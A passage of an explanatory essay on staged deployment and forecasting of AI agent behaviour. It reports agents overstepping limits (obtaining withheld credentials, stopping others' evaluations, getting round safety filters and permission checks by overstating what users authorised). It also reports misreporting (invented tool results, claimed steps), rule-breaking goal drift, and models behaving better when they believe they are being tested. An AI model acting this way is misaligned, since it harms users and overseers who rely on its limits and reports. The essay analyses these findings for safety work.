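In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit temporarily as a means to an end, then return to cutting emissions once the fund reached a certain size. The longer the agents spent on the temporary goal, the worse they were at going back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did very well even after 64 steps, and in 240 runs it never made a purchase that counted as drift. Across the models, the agents drifted more by keeping stocks they should have sold than by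 buying the wrong ones, which a reviewer who read only the list of trades would have found hard to see.

To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues also replaced the agent's earlier work with meaningless filler of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so the length of the run was not the main cause. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of strings. This suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

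If this is right, an agent's mistakes can lead to more mistakes, because each one stays in the record and becomes an example for the next step. But the experiment doesn't show how quickly mistakes would accumulate in other settings. The researchers warn that real agents rarely face such a simple choice of goals or such persistent pressure, and they advise against using their test to compare future models.

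### Newer models and inherited mistakes

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading experiment with newer models and a more explicit prompt. They also changed the score so that an agent could recover from a mistake. At each step t,

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right stocks − money in the wrong stocks) / total budget.

For an agent that has invested all its money, this score is the share in the wrong stocks, so an agent with 30% in the wrong stocks scores 0.3. This is the closest these studies come to measuring an agent's position, since the score depends only on where the money is now.

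Over 30 steps of pressure, drift stayed at or near zero in all the newer models. The researchers then had each model take over from GPT-4o mini after it had already drifted for 30 steps, and continue for ten more under the same instructions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had shown no drift of their own, continued in the wrong direction and generally drifted further. The versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash that reason before acting usually seemed to recognise the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the right goal.

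In a longer test with a temporary goal, most models again identified the correct goal but didn't fully act on it, so their statements about the goal would have wrongly suggested that the problem was over. These models put new money into the right stocks but didn't move the money they had already invested. Only GPT-5.1 reliably reached a score of zero within ten steps.

When a burn corrects a spacecraft's position and velocity, its earlier path no longer affects where it goes. An agent's earlier work normally stays in its context, so that work is part of its state. An engineer who corrects the latest file at an in-run checkpoint and tells the agent to carry on may leave fifty bad examples in that context. Menon and colleagues did not test what happens when a person points out the mistake, which might well help a lot. Still, their results are a reason to consider starting a fresh run after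 a serious error instead of continuing the old one.

They also found that some apparent drift came from unclear instructions. When they left out the explicit requirement to use the whole budget, including stocks the agent already held, GPT-5 mini no longer followed the goal perfectly. Apollo's controllers knew they wanted the spacecraft to pass 111 km above the Moon. If the people giving an agent its task haven't decided what they want that precisely, part of the measured error comes from their instructions.

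### The same model in a different job

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) studied software rather than trading. In each run, a coding agent completed 12 tasks in random order under a rule that favoured one value over another. One rule put speed above security by requiring the agent to rely on a stored login instead of checking again before sensitive operations. In some experiments, the code contained comments opposing the rule, which escalated from friendly tips from colleagues to warnings from the legal department. The researchers ran each experiment ten times with each of three models.

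When the rule favoured speed and the comments argued for security, GPT-5 mini broke the rule in none of its runs at the start and in all of them by the ninth task. Claude Haiku 4.5 never broke it, and Grok Code Fast 1 broke it in only one run. In general, GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 drifted towards security and privacy much more readily than away from them. Many people would prefer the resulting code, but an operator with a good reason for a rule needs to know whether the agent will follow it. A reviewer who checked only the first task would have wrongly concluded that GPT-5 mini would.

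This is the same model that showed no drift in the trading experiment and recovered even when it took over from one that had drifted. The growth rate in the formula evidently varies for the same model, depending on the task, the wording of the instructions and what the agent reads as it works. Controllers can use the laws of motion to calculate how a spacecraft's error will grow, but developers have to measure an agent's growth rate again for each kind of work, and a new document in the folder may change it.

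Deciding what counted as a deviation was also difficult, even though Saebo and colleagues had designed their rules to make it easy. They mainly searched the code for specific text, such as the command that checks a login, but they also used another model to judge whether the agent had broken the rule on purpose. In some experiments where the code contained no arguments against the rule, the text search found violations but the model judged none of them deliberate, which suggests that the agent had simply failed to follow the instruction properly.

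The two explanations call for different responses. A reminder may be enough for an agent that forgets a rule, but an agent that has decided the rule is wrong may break other rules of the same kind. The code looks the same in both cases, though agents sometimes state their reasons. Grok Code Fast 1, for example, told users that it was exporting records without anonymising them to preserve data for machine learning.

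### Steady errors and random ones

An agent may also go wrong without moving in any particular direction. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI models fail by systematically pursuing the wrong goal or by taking nonsensical actions that serve no goal. It splits a model's error into bias, which is the same every time, and variance, which differs between attempts at the same task, and measures incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance.

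Three agents should each refund £100. The first always refunds £110, so its error is all bias and its incoherence is 0. The second refunds £90 half the time and £110 the other half. It is also wrong by £10 every time, but its average refund is correct, so its error is all variance and its incoherence is 1. The third refunds £100 half the time and £120 the other half. Half of its mean squared error comes from bias and half from variance, so its incoherence is 0.5.

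A checkpoint works well for the first agent. A reviewer who reads a few refunds will see the mistake, and subtracting £10 from every refund fixes it permanently, much as a burn removes a velocity error. The same correction would double the second agent's average squared error, because it would then refund either £80 or £100. For that agent, someone has to check each refund or find out why the amounts vary.

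Hägele and colleagues found that failures became more incoherent as models spent longer reasoning and acting, across all the tasks and leading models they measured. The effect of model size varied between experiments. Incoherence is the share of error that is random, so a model that makes very few mistakes can still be highly incoherent. Greater incoherence in long runs makes checkpoints less informative, because a reviewer can infer less from one failed attempt about the next. It is also somewhat reassuring about the risk of agents steadily pursuing their own goals, because inconsistent errors are less likely to add up to a plan.

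### Where the line falls

Checkpoints work for spacecraft, but some harder cases show that the distinction between measurable physical objects and agent behaviour doesn't quite explain why.

Weather is a physical system, and forecasters have thousands of instruments and know the laws of moving air well. Yet a forecast for a particular afternoon is of little use more than about two weeks ahead, because by then small errors in the starting measurements have grown too large. Forecasters cope by measuring again and making a new forecast. This is a kind of checkpoint, and it is very useful to somebody deciding when to harvest, but it corrects only the forecast, since nobody can put the weather itself back on course with a small push.

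A self-driving car has both a measurable trajectory and behaviour that is harder to predict. Its sensors track its position and speed closely, and physics largely determines its motion over the next half second. At 50 km/h the car will travel about seven metres in that time, and it can't turn at a right angle whatever command its software sends. Over the next ten seconds, its path depends on whether the software classifies a shape at the kerb as a child or a bin. The software learned to make such classifications from examples, so engineers can't look them up in a list of rules. Even a perfect record of the car's position over an hour would not be enough to predict how it will respond to the next shape.

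When an agent updates a company's database and the system logs every change exactly, the company knows the state of its data better than NASA ever knew the position of Apollo 11. If the agent changes a refund from £40 to £400, a reviewer can see both figures and restore the old one. The first premise therefore holds completely for what has happened to the database. But the log doesn't show whether £400 was right, since that depends on what the customer paid and what the company promised her. It also doesn't show what the agent will do with the next refund.

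The important difference seems to be whether people know a system's state and its dynamics, the rules by which one state leads to the next. For Apollo 11, navigators knew both. For Mars Climate Orbiter, they knew the dynamics but were wrong about the state. Forecasters know the dynamics of weather, but they do not know its state precisely enough to predict far ahead. The outward state of the car and the database agent is well measured, but their next move depends on a learned decision rule that nobody can write down in a usable form.

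One objection is that a developer does, in a literal sense, know an AI model's state and dynamics. The developer has the numbers that make up the model and the text it has processed so far, and can fix the random choices used to pick each word, which is enough to compute the next word. In this respect an agent is more predictable than a spacecraft, whose engines never fire exactly as planned.

Apollo's controllers could calculate days of flight in advance from a few numbers, but the developer of an AI agent generally has to run the model to find out what it will do. The agent's next action also depends on what it reads next, such as a web page, an error message or a customer's reply, and the developer doesn't have those in advance. The result of a run therefore holds only for the messages the developer thought to include. A company that wants to know how its database agent will handle next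 month's refunds has to estimate this from tests and past runs.

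## How well later behaviour can be predicted

The argument's second premise is that people can bound an agent's behaviour until the next checkpoint. Permissions block some actions, but people have to forecast what the agent will do with the actions it is still allowed. Two developers have published detailed accounts of trying to make such forecasts. OpenAI estimated how often a new model would misbehave in ordinary conversations, then checked its estimates against real use. Anthropic tested a model for 24 hours before letting its staff use it widely as an agent, and later reported what those tests had missed.

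### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI's method, deployment simulation, replays past conversations with a model that the company has not yet released. Suppose a ChatGPT user was discussing mortgages with an older model, and her third message asked what she would pay each month at 5% interest. The researchers keep the conversation up to and including that message, delete the older model's answer, and have the new model write one instead. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

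1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent use, each with the conversation that led up to it.
2. Have the new model write the next answer to each.
3. Search the answers with an automated auditor for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Write fixed grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, and have another model count how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast.
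5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare.

The method is informative here because its fifth step shows how far off the forecasts were. But the counts are only as accurate as the grader, and for some kinds of deception the grader has to read the model's written reasoning to tell a lie from a mistake.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The main results are therefore about a chat assistant that sometimes uses tools.

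The method also simulates only one answer. If the new model replies with a question, nobody knows what the user would have said next. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and saw no meaningful improvement. That is plausible for short chats, but assuming the same of agents would be riskier, since the trading experiments suggest that an agent can copy its own earlier mistakes.

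### How the forecasts turned out

The researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, from sexual content to lying about what a tool had returned. They registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release, they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results.

 The researchers could not have fitted the later forecasts to the outcome, but they did not make them entirely in advance either.

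They compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One uses challenging prompts, real prompts that OpenAI selected because they had made earlier models misbehave. The other assumes that each rate will be the same as it was for the previous model.

The simulation was better than the challenging prompts at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. Across three releases and nine kinds of forbidden content, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the challenging prompts in 7. Three of the prompts' six misses involved extremist content, which the prompts had not elicited from any of the models, so they gave no predicted direction.

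Assuming no change was much harder to beat. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours for GPT-5.4, but slightly worse on average. A statistical test of its advantage gave p = 0.66, above the usual 0.05 cutoff for significance. The same test had given 0.20 before the researchers corrected a copying error in one of GPT-5.2's rates.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) argues that the behaviours whose rates change a lot are the most important to forecast. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted the rate better than assuming no change for 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. This is a reasonable defence of the simulation, but nobody knows before release which rates will change. A manager at a checkpoint has only the forecasts, so she needs to know how often a forecast of a large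 change turns out to be correct.

The published figures allow a rough check. Eight of the 20 forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5. All rates are per 100,000 answers:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
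| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Reasoning that it is in a test | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Five of the eight rates moved in the forecast direction. The other three were forecast to fall but rose. This count is harsher than the researchers' own, which compares one simulation with another and so cancels out any constant bias. But a company deciding whether to release a model cares about the real rate, and wrongly forecasting an improvement is more dangerous than wrongly forecasting a decline in behaviour.

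The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. This behaviour was 21 times as common as forecast. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how much anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

Most errors were much smaller. OpenAI reports that the median forecast across the releases was off by a factor of 1.5. Five of the GPT-5.4 forecasts were off by more than a factor of two, all of them too low. If every forecast had been multiplied by four, 19 of the 20 real rates would have been no higher than forecast. A cautious developer could add a margin like that, though the next model might need a different one.

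The researchers also report a high correlation (0.91) between forecast and real rates, but assuming no change would probably give a high correlation too, because some of these behaviours are a hundred times as common as others.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because the simulation differs from the real product, or because people start having different conversations. After GPT-5.4 was released, Williams and colleagues measured these two sources of error separately. They used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations with users, so any difference from the real rates had to come from the simulation. They then compared this replay with the original one, which used GPT-5.2's conversations, to see how much the change in conversations mattered.

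The largest errors came mainly from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. This is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will ask next month. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the simulation generated answers with different software from the real product's. They say they have since fixed this, but the fix still needs to be confirmed with forecasts for a later model.

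For a typical behaviour, the rate also varied more from week to week within one release than it did from one model to the next. OpenAI was changing the models' standing instructions during this time, so users may not be responsible for all of the weekly variation. Either way, a rate describes a model in a particular use, so a forecast that is good for March may be poor for June.

Deployment simulation can also find problems that nobody thought to look for. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the automated auditor found it in a simulation of that release. But the researchers ran this search afterwards, and it is their only example. The behaviour was also fairly common, so the result is weak evidence about whether the auditor would find a subtle problem.

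### Forecasting what agents do

Agent runs are harder to replay than chats. A coding agent needs files to read and commands to run, and both may have changed since the original run. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could also cause the harm the forecast is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore used another model to simulate the tools. When the agent runs a command, this model writes the output the command would probably have produced. It can use the record of the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool results and read-only versions of network services. The researchers used about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI employees had worked with Codex.

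In one test, a judge model had to tell a real continuation of a run from a simulated one. When the tool simulator had no extra information, the judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had all of the extra information, the judge did so 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would give. The judge and the simulator were both based on GPT-5.4, so a better judge might still see a difference.

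In another test, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's runs with GPT-5.4. The rates of misbehaviour were similar to the real ones, "just about, within error bars", in OpenAI's words. These tests support the claim that the simulated tools are realistic, but they don't show that the method can forecast how a different model will behave as an agent. The researchers forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but they report no comparison with what GPT-5.5 later did.

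The simulator's forecasts are also likely to be weakest for new behaviour, which is what a manager at a stage gate most wants to know about. The record of the original run helps the simulator most when the new model does much the same as the old one. If the new model takes a substantially different path, the simulator has to invent more of what the agent sees.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, show that forecasts depend heavily on having relevant past conversations. They replayed about 100,000 public chats from 2023 and 2024 with recent OpenAI models. The resulting forecasts were useful for ordinary chat failures. For the six kinds of misbehaviour most associated with agents, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, forecast errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. Short chats from 2023 contain few of the situations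 in which an agent makes such claims. A company that gives its agent a new tool has a similar problem, because none of the agent's earlier runs involve that tool.

### Why rare failures escape tests

Even a perfect simulation misses failures that are too rare to turn up in it. If an agent does something harmful in a fraction p of its runs, independently each time, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is

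1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a behaviour occurs in 1 of 10,000 runs, testers have about a 10% chance of seeing it in 1,000 test runs. They would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. In 100,000 runs of real use, it will almost certainly happen, about ten times on average.

At sixty jobs a day, the ticket company would take about four and a half years to reach 100,000 runs. A developer with a thousand such customers would reach that number in less than two days. The developer is much more likely than any one customer to encounter the failure soon after release. If the developer can see its customers' runs, it is also much better placed to detect the failure.

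OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. More computing power lowers this limit, but slowly. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million conversations.

One way to predict rare behaviours is to extrapolate from a small test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated how likely each prompt was to produce a harmful response, instead of only recording whether it did. The highest of these probabilities rises fairly regularly as the number of prompts grows, so the researchers could measure the trend in a small sample and extend it. Their forecasts worked for up to about 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested.

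This is a large gain, but only for more prompts of the same kind. Williams and colleagues suggest that future simulations could estimate how often rare failures occur by oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the oversampling. They warn that this would still not be enough to predict failures that arise from a new ability if the old conversations give the model little chance to use it.

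### Anthropic's 24-hour window

Anthropic faced this problem with Claude Mythos Preview, which it later restricted to selected partners because of the model's skill at hacking. Anthropic had normally let staff use a new model as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Mythos Preview was so much more capable than its predecessors that the company added a stage gate. For 24 hours, nobody outside a small group could use the model, including in internal agentic tools such as Claude Code.

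During that time, staff ran about a dozen sets of tests in parallel, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document it published with the model. An automated auditor tested the model in invented situations. Security specialists tried to get it to steal cryptographic keys or the numbers that make up the model. Other staff checked whether it was hiding dangerous abilities, reviewed its recent behaviour in training, and replayed a week of real prompts from the company's coding agents. Staff then combined the findings into one recommendation for research leaders to review.

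The team found no evidence that the model was consistently pursuing goals of its own, and recommended going ahead. But the tests also found that the model sometimes made up steps it claimed to have completed, and that it was better than its predecessor at carrying out a secondary task without a monitor noticing. Anthropic released it to staff on 24 February 2026.

The most concerning behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored internal use. When a researcher asked an early version to stop one evaluation, it stopped everyone else's similar evaluations too, despite specific warnings to be careful. Another time, it published internal technical material against the user's wishes. In several cases, it obtained login credentials that Anthropic had deliberately kept from it. The company counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with early versions, and says it did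 not know how risky those versions were when it first deployed them.

Anthropic gives three reasons why the window missed this behaviour:

- Its automated auditor has trouble imitating very long runs, and many of the worst behaviours are so rare that testers need a large number of runs to see them.
- A small group of testers can't provide the variety of work that the model meets once the whole company uses it.
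- With only 24 hours, the testers concentrated on the most blatant failures.

Early versions broke a rule and then tried to hide it in fewer than 0.001% of interactions, which is so rare that a test of 1,000 interactions would have had less than a 1% chance of including a single case. Running many more tests wouldn't solve the other two problems, because repeating the same short, artificial tasks doesn't show how an agent behaves in a long session on a colleague's computer.

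The incidents also show why a forecast of the rate of misbehaviour can be misleading on its own, since risk can rise while the rate falls. In tests of its tendencies, every version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic used appeared safer than the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. Yet the company thought the new model probably posed a greater risk from misaligned behaviour than any model it had released, because it could do more damage when it went wrong and people gave it harder work with less supervision. If failures become half as common but each does ten times the damage, the expected harm is five times as great.

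Anthropic still thinks the window was worthwhile, and said it would repeat it for future models with practice runs and more tests inside its real agentic tools. That seems right. A day's delay does little harm, and the tests might have caught a model that would steal keys, though a pass was only weak evidence about rare behaviour in long runs. The company's monitoring later revealed the problems while the model was in limited use, and Anthropic changed the training in response, as advocates of staged deployment would hope. But the monitoring found the problems only after they had occurred, and some of the behaviour had already done damage.

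Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk assessment published on the same day, adds that the company found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. The company did not consider them a significant safety risk for this model, but said they reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models".

### What Anthropic reported about later models

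The system card for Claude Mythos Preview had a separate section on a window before internal use. Anthropic's *System Cards* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 (June) and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September) have no such section, but both include findings from monitoring the model in use or in pilot use.

Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1 and found rare cases where the model worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In a few other cases, it launched other agents without permission checks. Together, these cases made up fewer than 1 in 10,000 monitored responses, so a test of 1,000 responses would probably have missed them.

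Anthropic's overall forecast of the risk from misaligned behaviour also rose, from very low in June to low in September. The company cited greater uncertainty after its models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. Tests before release had not settled how large the risk was, and the company was still revising its estimate as it learned from events.

### Which predictions are good enough

OpenAI has shown that developers can forecast how often a fairly common failure will occur in familiar kinds of chat use, usually to within a factor of two or three. For agents, it has shown that realistic replay is possible, which is an important step, but it has not yet shown a successful forecast.

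Bai and colleagues found that an agent's next action can be partly predicted, but the details often become clear only just before the agent acts. A prediction that late can help an automatic filter decide whether to block a command, but it doesn't help a manager who has to decide today what the agent may do for the next month.

Behaviour under new conditions remains hard to predict. A replay of old work contains no examples of an agent using a new tool, and a short test contains few of the long, varied runs that occur when more people use the agent. More data from the old conditions may not help, as in Bellot and colleagues' treatment example.

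Suppose the ticket company replays last month's jobs with a new model and forecasts five bad fixes in every 1,000. If the manager applies the factor of four from GPT-5.4, she should prepare for 20 in every 1,000, or about 36 a month at sixty jobs a day. If her engineers can find and reverse that many, the forecast is precise enough for her to reasonably let the new model do the same work with the same permissions.

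She can't treat the deletion of the customer database in the same way. If it would happen once in 100,000 runs, her replay will almost certainly show no deletions, and her estimate will still be zero after she multiplies it by four. She has to block the agent from deleting the database, or have a person approve the command. For rare and serious failures, the second premise therefore depends on what the agent can do before the next checkpoint, and very little on a forecast of what it will choose to do.

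## What a clean record at one stage shows about the next

Suppose the ticket company's engineers review 250 of the agent's fixes and find no serious error. Consistent with the third premise, this record is evidence about how the agent will behave at the next stage. But the agent's failure rate could still be higher than most people would guess. The record is also informative only if the agent keeps doing similar work in a similar way, and giving it more autonomy often changes the work or how the agent does it.

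### The rule of three

OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to know how likely their tests were to catch a failure of a given frequency. The manager has seen no failures and instead wants to know how frequent they could still be.

If the agent's rate of serious failure is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 5%, 250 clean runs would be almost impossible. With a rate of 0.1%, they would happen 78% of the time. The usual convention is to rule out every rate at which so clean a record would turn up less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains is the 95% upper bound, and it satisfies

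(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

The rule of three puts a 95% upper bound of about 1.2% on the rate of serious failures after 250 clean cases. If a manager then lets the agent do 10,000 jobs, she can't rule out about 120 serious failures. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the record doesn't show that.

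| Clean cases | Time at sixty jobs a day | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures still possible in the next 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 4 days | 1.2% | 120 |
| 1,250 | 3 weeks | 0.24% | 24 |
| 3,000 | 50 days | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 500 days | 0.01% | 1 |

The company would need well over a year of clean work to support a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. Utah's threshold of 250 prescriptions is at the top of the table.

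The calculation treats the runs as independent. If the 250 fixes covered only 50 different faults, with five near-copies of each, and the agent handles copies alike, the engineers have seen only 50 independent cases and the bound rises to about 6%. The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every failure. If the runs are independent but reviewers notice only half of the serious failures, the bound doubles from 1.2% to 2.4%. Finally, the calculation assumes that the later jobs are the same mix as the earlier ones.

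### Widening in small steps

Reliability engineers point out that nobody needs to justify a system's whole future at once. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) gives the example of the Airbus A320 series, which had already made more than 62 million flights. Flight tests before certification might provide about a thousand, too few to support a claim about all the flights that follow. But only a few aircraft fly at first, so regulators could ask for confidence in just the first six months. If those months pass without a failure, they add to the evidence for the next six, when the fleet is larger.

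*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) works out how much confidence a record of safe operation justifies that a system will stay safe, with self-driving vehicles as the example. The calculation starts with a prior probability P, judged before any of the record comes in, that the system has no dangerous fault and will never cause a mishap. With probability 1 − P, it has such a fault and will cause a mishap sooner or later.

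Let x be the chance that a faulty system would have got through the record so far without a mishap. If the next stage has k times as many cases as the record, a faulty system gets through both with probability x^(k+1). By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the next stage passes without a mishap is

[P + (1 − P)·x^(k+1)] / [P + (1 − P)·x].

Nobody knows x, so the method uses the value that makes this fraction smallest. With P = 0.9 and a next stage five times as large as the record, that value is about 0.69 and the fraction is 94%. This worst case is a fault rare enough that it probably caused no mishap in the record, but common enough that it probably will in the next stage. With a record of 250 cases, such a fault would cause a mishap in about one case in 670.

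The result depends only on P and k. For 95% confidence in a next stage without mishaps, Bishop and colleagues give these values:

| Size of next stage relative to the record | Cases, if the record is 250 | Prior belief needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 times | 50 | 50% |
| 1 time | 250 | 82% |
| 5 times | 1,250 | 92% |
| 10 times | 2,500 | 93% |
| 100 times | 25,000 | 95% |

A clean record therefore adds useful confidence when the next step is modest. Someone who was initially 82% sure that the agent had no dangerous fault can, after 250 clean cases, be 95% sure that the next 250 will be clean. If they are, she can be 95% sure about the next 500, then the next 1,000, and the sixth such step covers 8,000 cases. If she instead went straight from 250 cases to 10,000, a factor of 40, the same formula shows that she would need a prior belief of about 94% to be 95% sure, so the 250 clean cases would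 add only one percentage point.

Small stages let people discover an agent's faults sooner, but they don't lower its failure rate. If the true failure rate is 1.2%, a stage of 250 cases contains about three failures before the next checkpoint, while a stage of 10,000 contains about 120.

The schedule also has to allow for growth in use. With a constant fleet and k = 5, two clean months support the next ten. If new vehicles enter service at a constant rate, the allowance runs out sooner, and a clean record covers a future period only √(k + 1) − 1 times as long as the past one. That is about 1.45 times for k = 5 and 0.41 times for k = 1. If the ticket company adds users to its agent at a steady rate, a clean year with k = 1 would cover about the next five months. Bishop and colleagues also show that a sudden increase in the growth rate shortens the period covered, and that making the increase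 in two steps lessens the drop.

### Where the prior belief comes from

A high P is hard to justify for an AI agent, because hardly anyone could be 82% sure that a language model will never make a serious mistake. Bishop and colleagues don't think a failure rate of zero is generally plausible for complex systems that depend on machine learning. They find it more plausible for a simple safety monitor in a controlled environment, such as one that brakes when a fixed obstacle gets too close.

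The ticket company has something similar in its harness. An engineer might be 95% sure that a short, well-tested rule always blocks the command that deletes the customer database. That would give her the prior belief the method needs. But her confidence would come from checking the rule, and she would have most of it without watching any runs.

If engineers claim only that the failure rate is tiny, rather than zero, most of the risk can come from the chance that they are wrong. In workshop slides, Strigini (2025) supposes that engineers are 90% sure a system fails once in 10 million missions, and that if they are wrong it fails once in 100. The overall chance of failure is then about 1 in 1,000, almost all of it from the 10% doubt, so improving the favourable figure would barely change the total. Strigini suggests adding a backup claim. If the engineers could show that the system fails at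 most once in 10,000 missions even when their main claim is wrong, the overall chance would fall to about 1 in 100,000. For an agent, a cap on spending or a block on the database could support such a claim, because it limits the damage whether or not the engineers are right about the model.

This form of the argument works only if there have been no mishaps. Bishop and colleagues think that is reasonable early on, because an accident in the first 100,000 km would be alarming in a car that is supposed to have fewer than one per 100 million km. This requirement also makes the method better suited to the publication of card numbers than to ordinary bad fixes, which the ticket company expects occasionally and can count.

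### When the tasks change

All of this assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. At most stage gates, people change the use on purpose.

Suppose 245 of the 250 clean fixes were to the login pages and five were to the payment pages, and the manager now wants the agent to work mainly on payments. The overall bound of 1.2% is of little use to her, because five clean cases alone are consistent with a failure rate of up to 45%. She could count each kind of work separately, as Utah now does for each medication group, but then each kind would need its own 250 cases.

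The old record may still provide some evidence about the new stage. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much for a self-driving vehicle that moves to easier conditions, where difficult situations occur in 9% of scenarios instead of 14%. After 200 clean scenarios in the new conditions and none in the old, confidence that the vehicle is safe enough is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old conditions raises it to about 89.9%. It then levels off, because more old scenarios can't remove the doubt about whether the new conditions really are easier. Clean scenarios in the new conditions raise confidence much faster.

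The vehicle example is a favorable case because the new conditions are easier. The ticket company is moving its agent to harder and more consequential work. The agent's old record is still useful, for instance as evidence that it can run the tests and follow the house style, but it can't be used to bound the agent's failure rate in payments.

### When the model changes

Updating the model raises the same problem, even if the work doesn't change. Bishop and colleagues say that people can keep using the old record if they can convincingly show that the update did not make the system less safe. If the update made the system safer, judging it by the old record errs only on the side of caution. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes later methods of this kind for vehicles whose software keeps changing. These methods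 also rely on assumptions about improvement.

For language models that assumption is risky. Three of the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI forecast would be substantially rarer in GPT-5.4 than in its predecessor were more common instead. An update can also be a big improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. The company's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in the product, and Astra did so 0% of the time. The rule of three applies to this zero too, so a hundred clean cases, for example, would still be compatible with a rate of 3%.

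Frequent updates also limit how long a record can get. OpenAI's study of forecasts covered four releases in about seven months, or roughly one every ten weeks. In ten weeks the ticket company's agent does about 4,200 jobs. If the count restarts with each release, even a perfect record can't show a failure rate much below 1 in 1,400. The company could stay on an old version for longer, but it would miss the improvements.

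### When people watch less

Later stages usually involve less review. If an agent behaves well partly because it expects people to check its work, its record under full review doesn't show how it will behave when they check less.

In an extreme case, an agent behaves perfectly whenever it thinks someone is checking. If it thought so in 90% of the 250 clean runs, only the other 25 are evidence about how it behaves unsupervised, and the upper bound for those is about 11%.

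Researchers have mostly studied a related ability, evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 records came from tests and which came from real use. They scored each model on how reliably it ranked test records as more test-like than records of real use. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three commercial families (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google), the newest model scored highest.

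These scores measure what models can do when asked directly. They don't show that a model considers whether it is being tested unprompted, or that it would act differently if it did. The measurement is also sensitive to which model wrote the conversation. Li and colleagues found that this accounted for about 11% of the variation in how test-like a conversation seemed, and every judge rated conversations with Claude models as more like real use. Replacing up to nine of the latest messages did not remove this effect, which is a problem for tests that replay old conversations with a new model to look realistic.

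### Whether models act on it

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reports that models often act more aligned when they think they are being tested. In a September 2025 study, Apollo and OpenAI found that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, sometimes remarked that a task looked like a test of alignment, and that these remarks affected how often it misbehaved.

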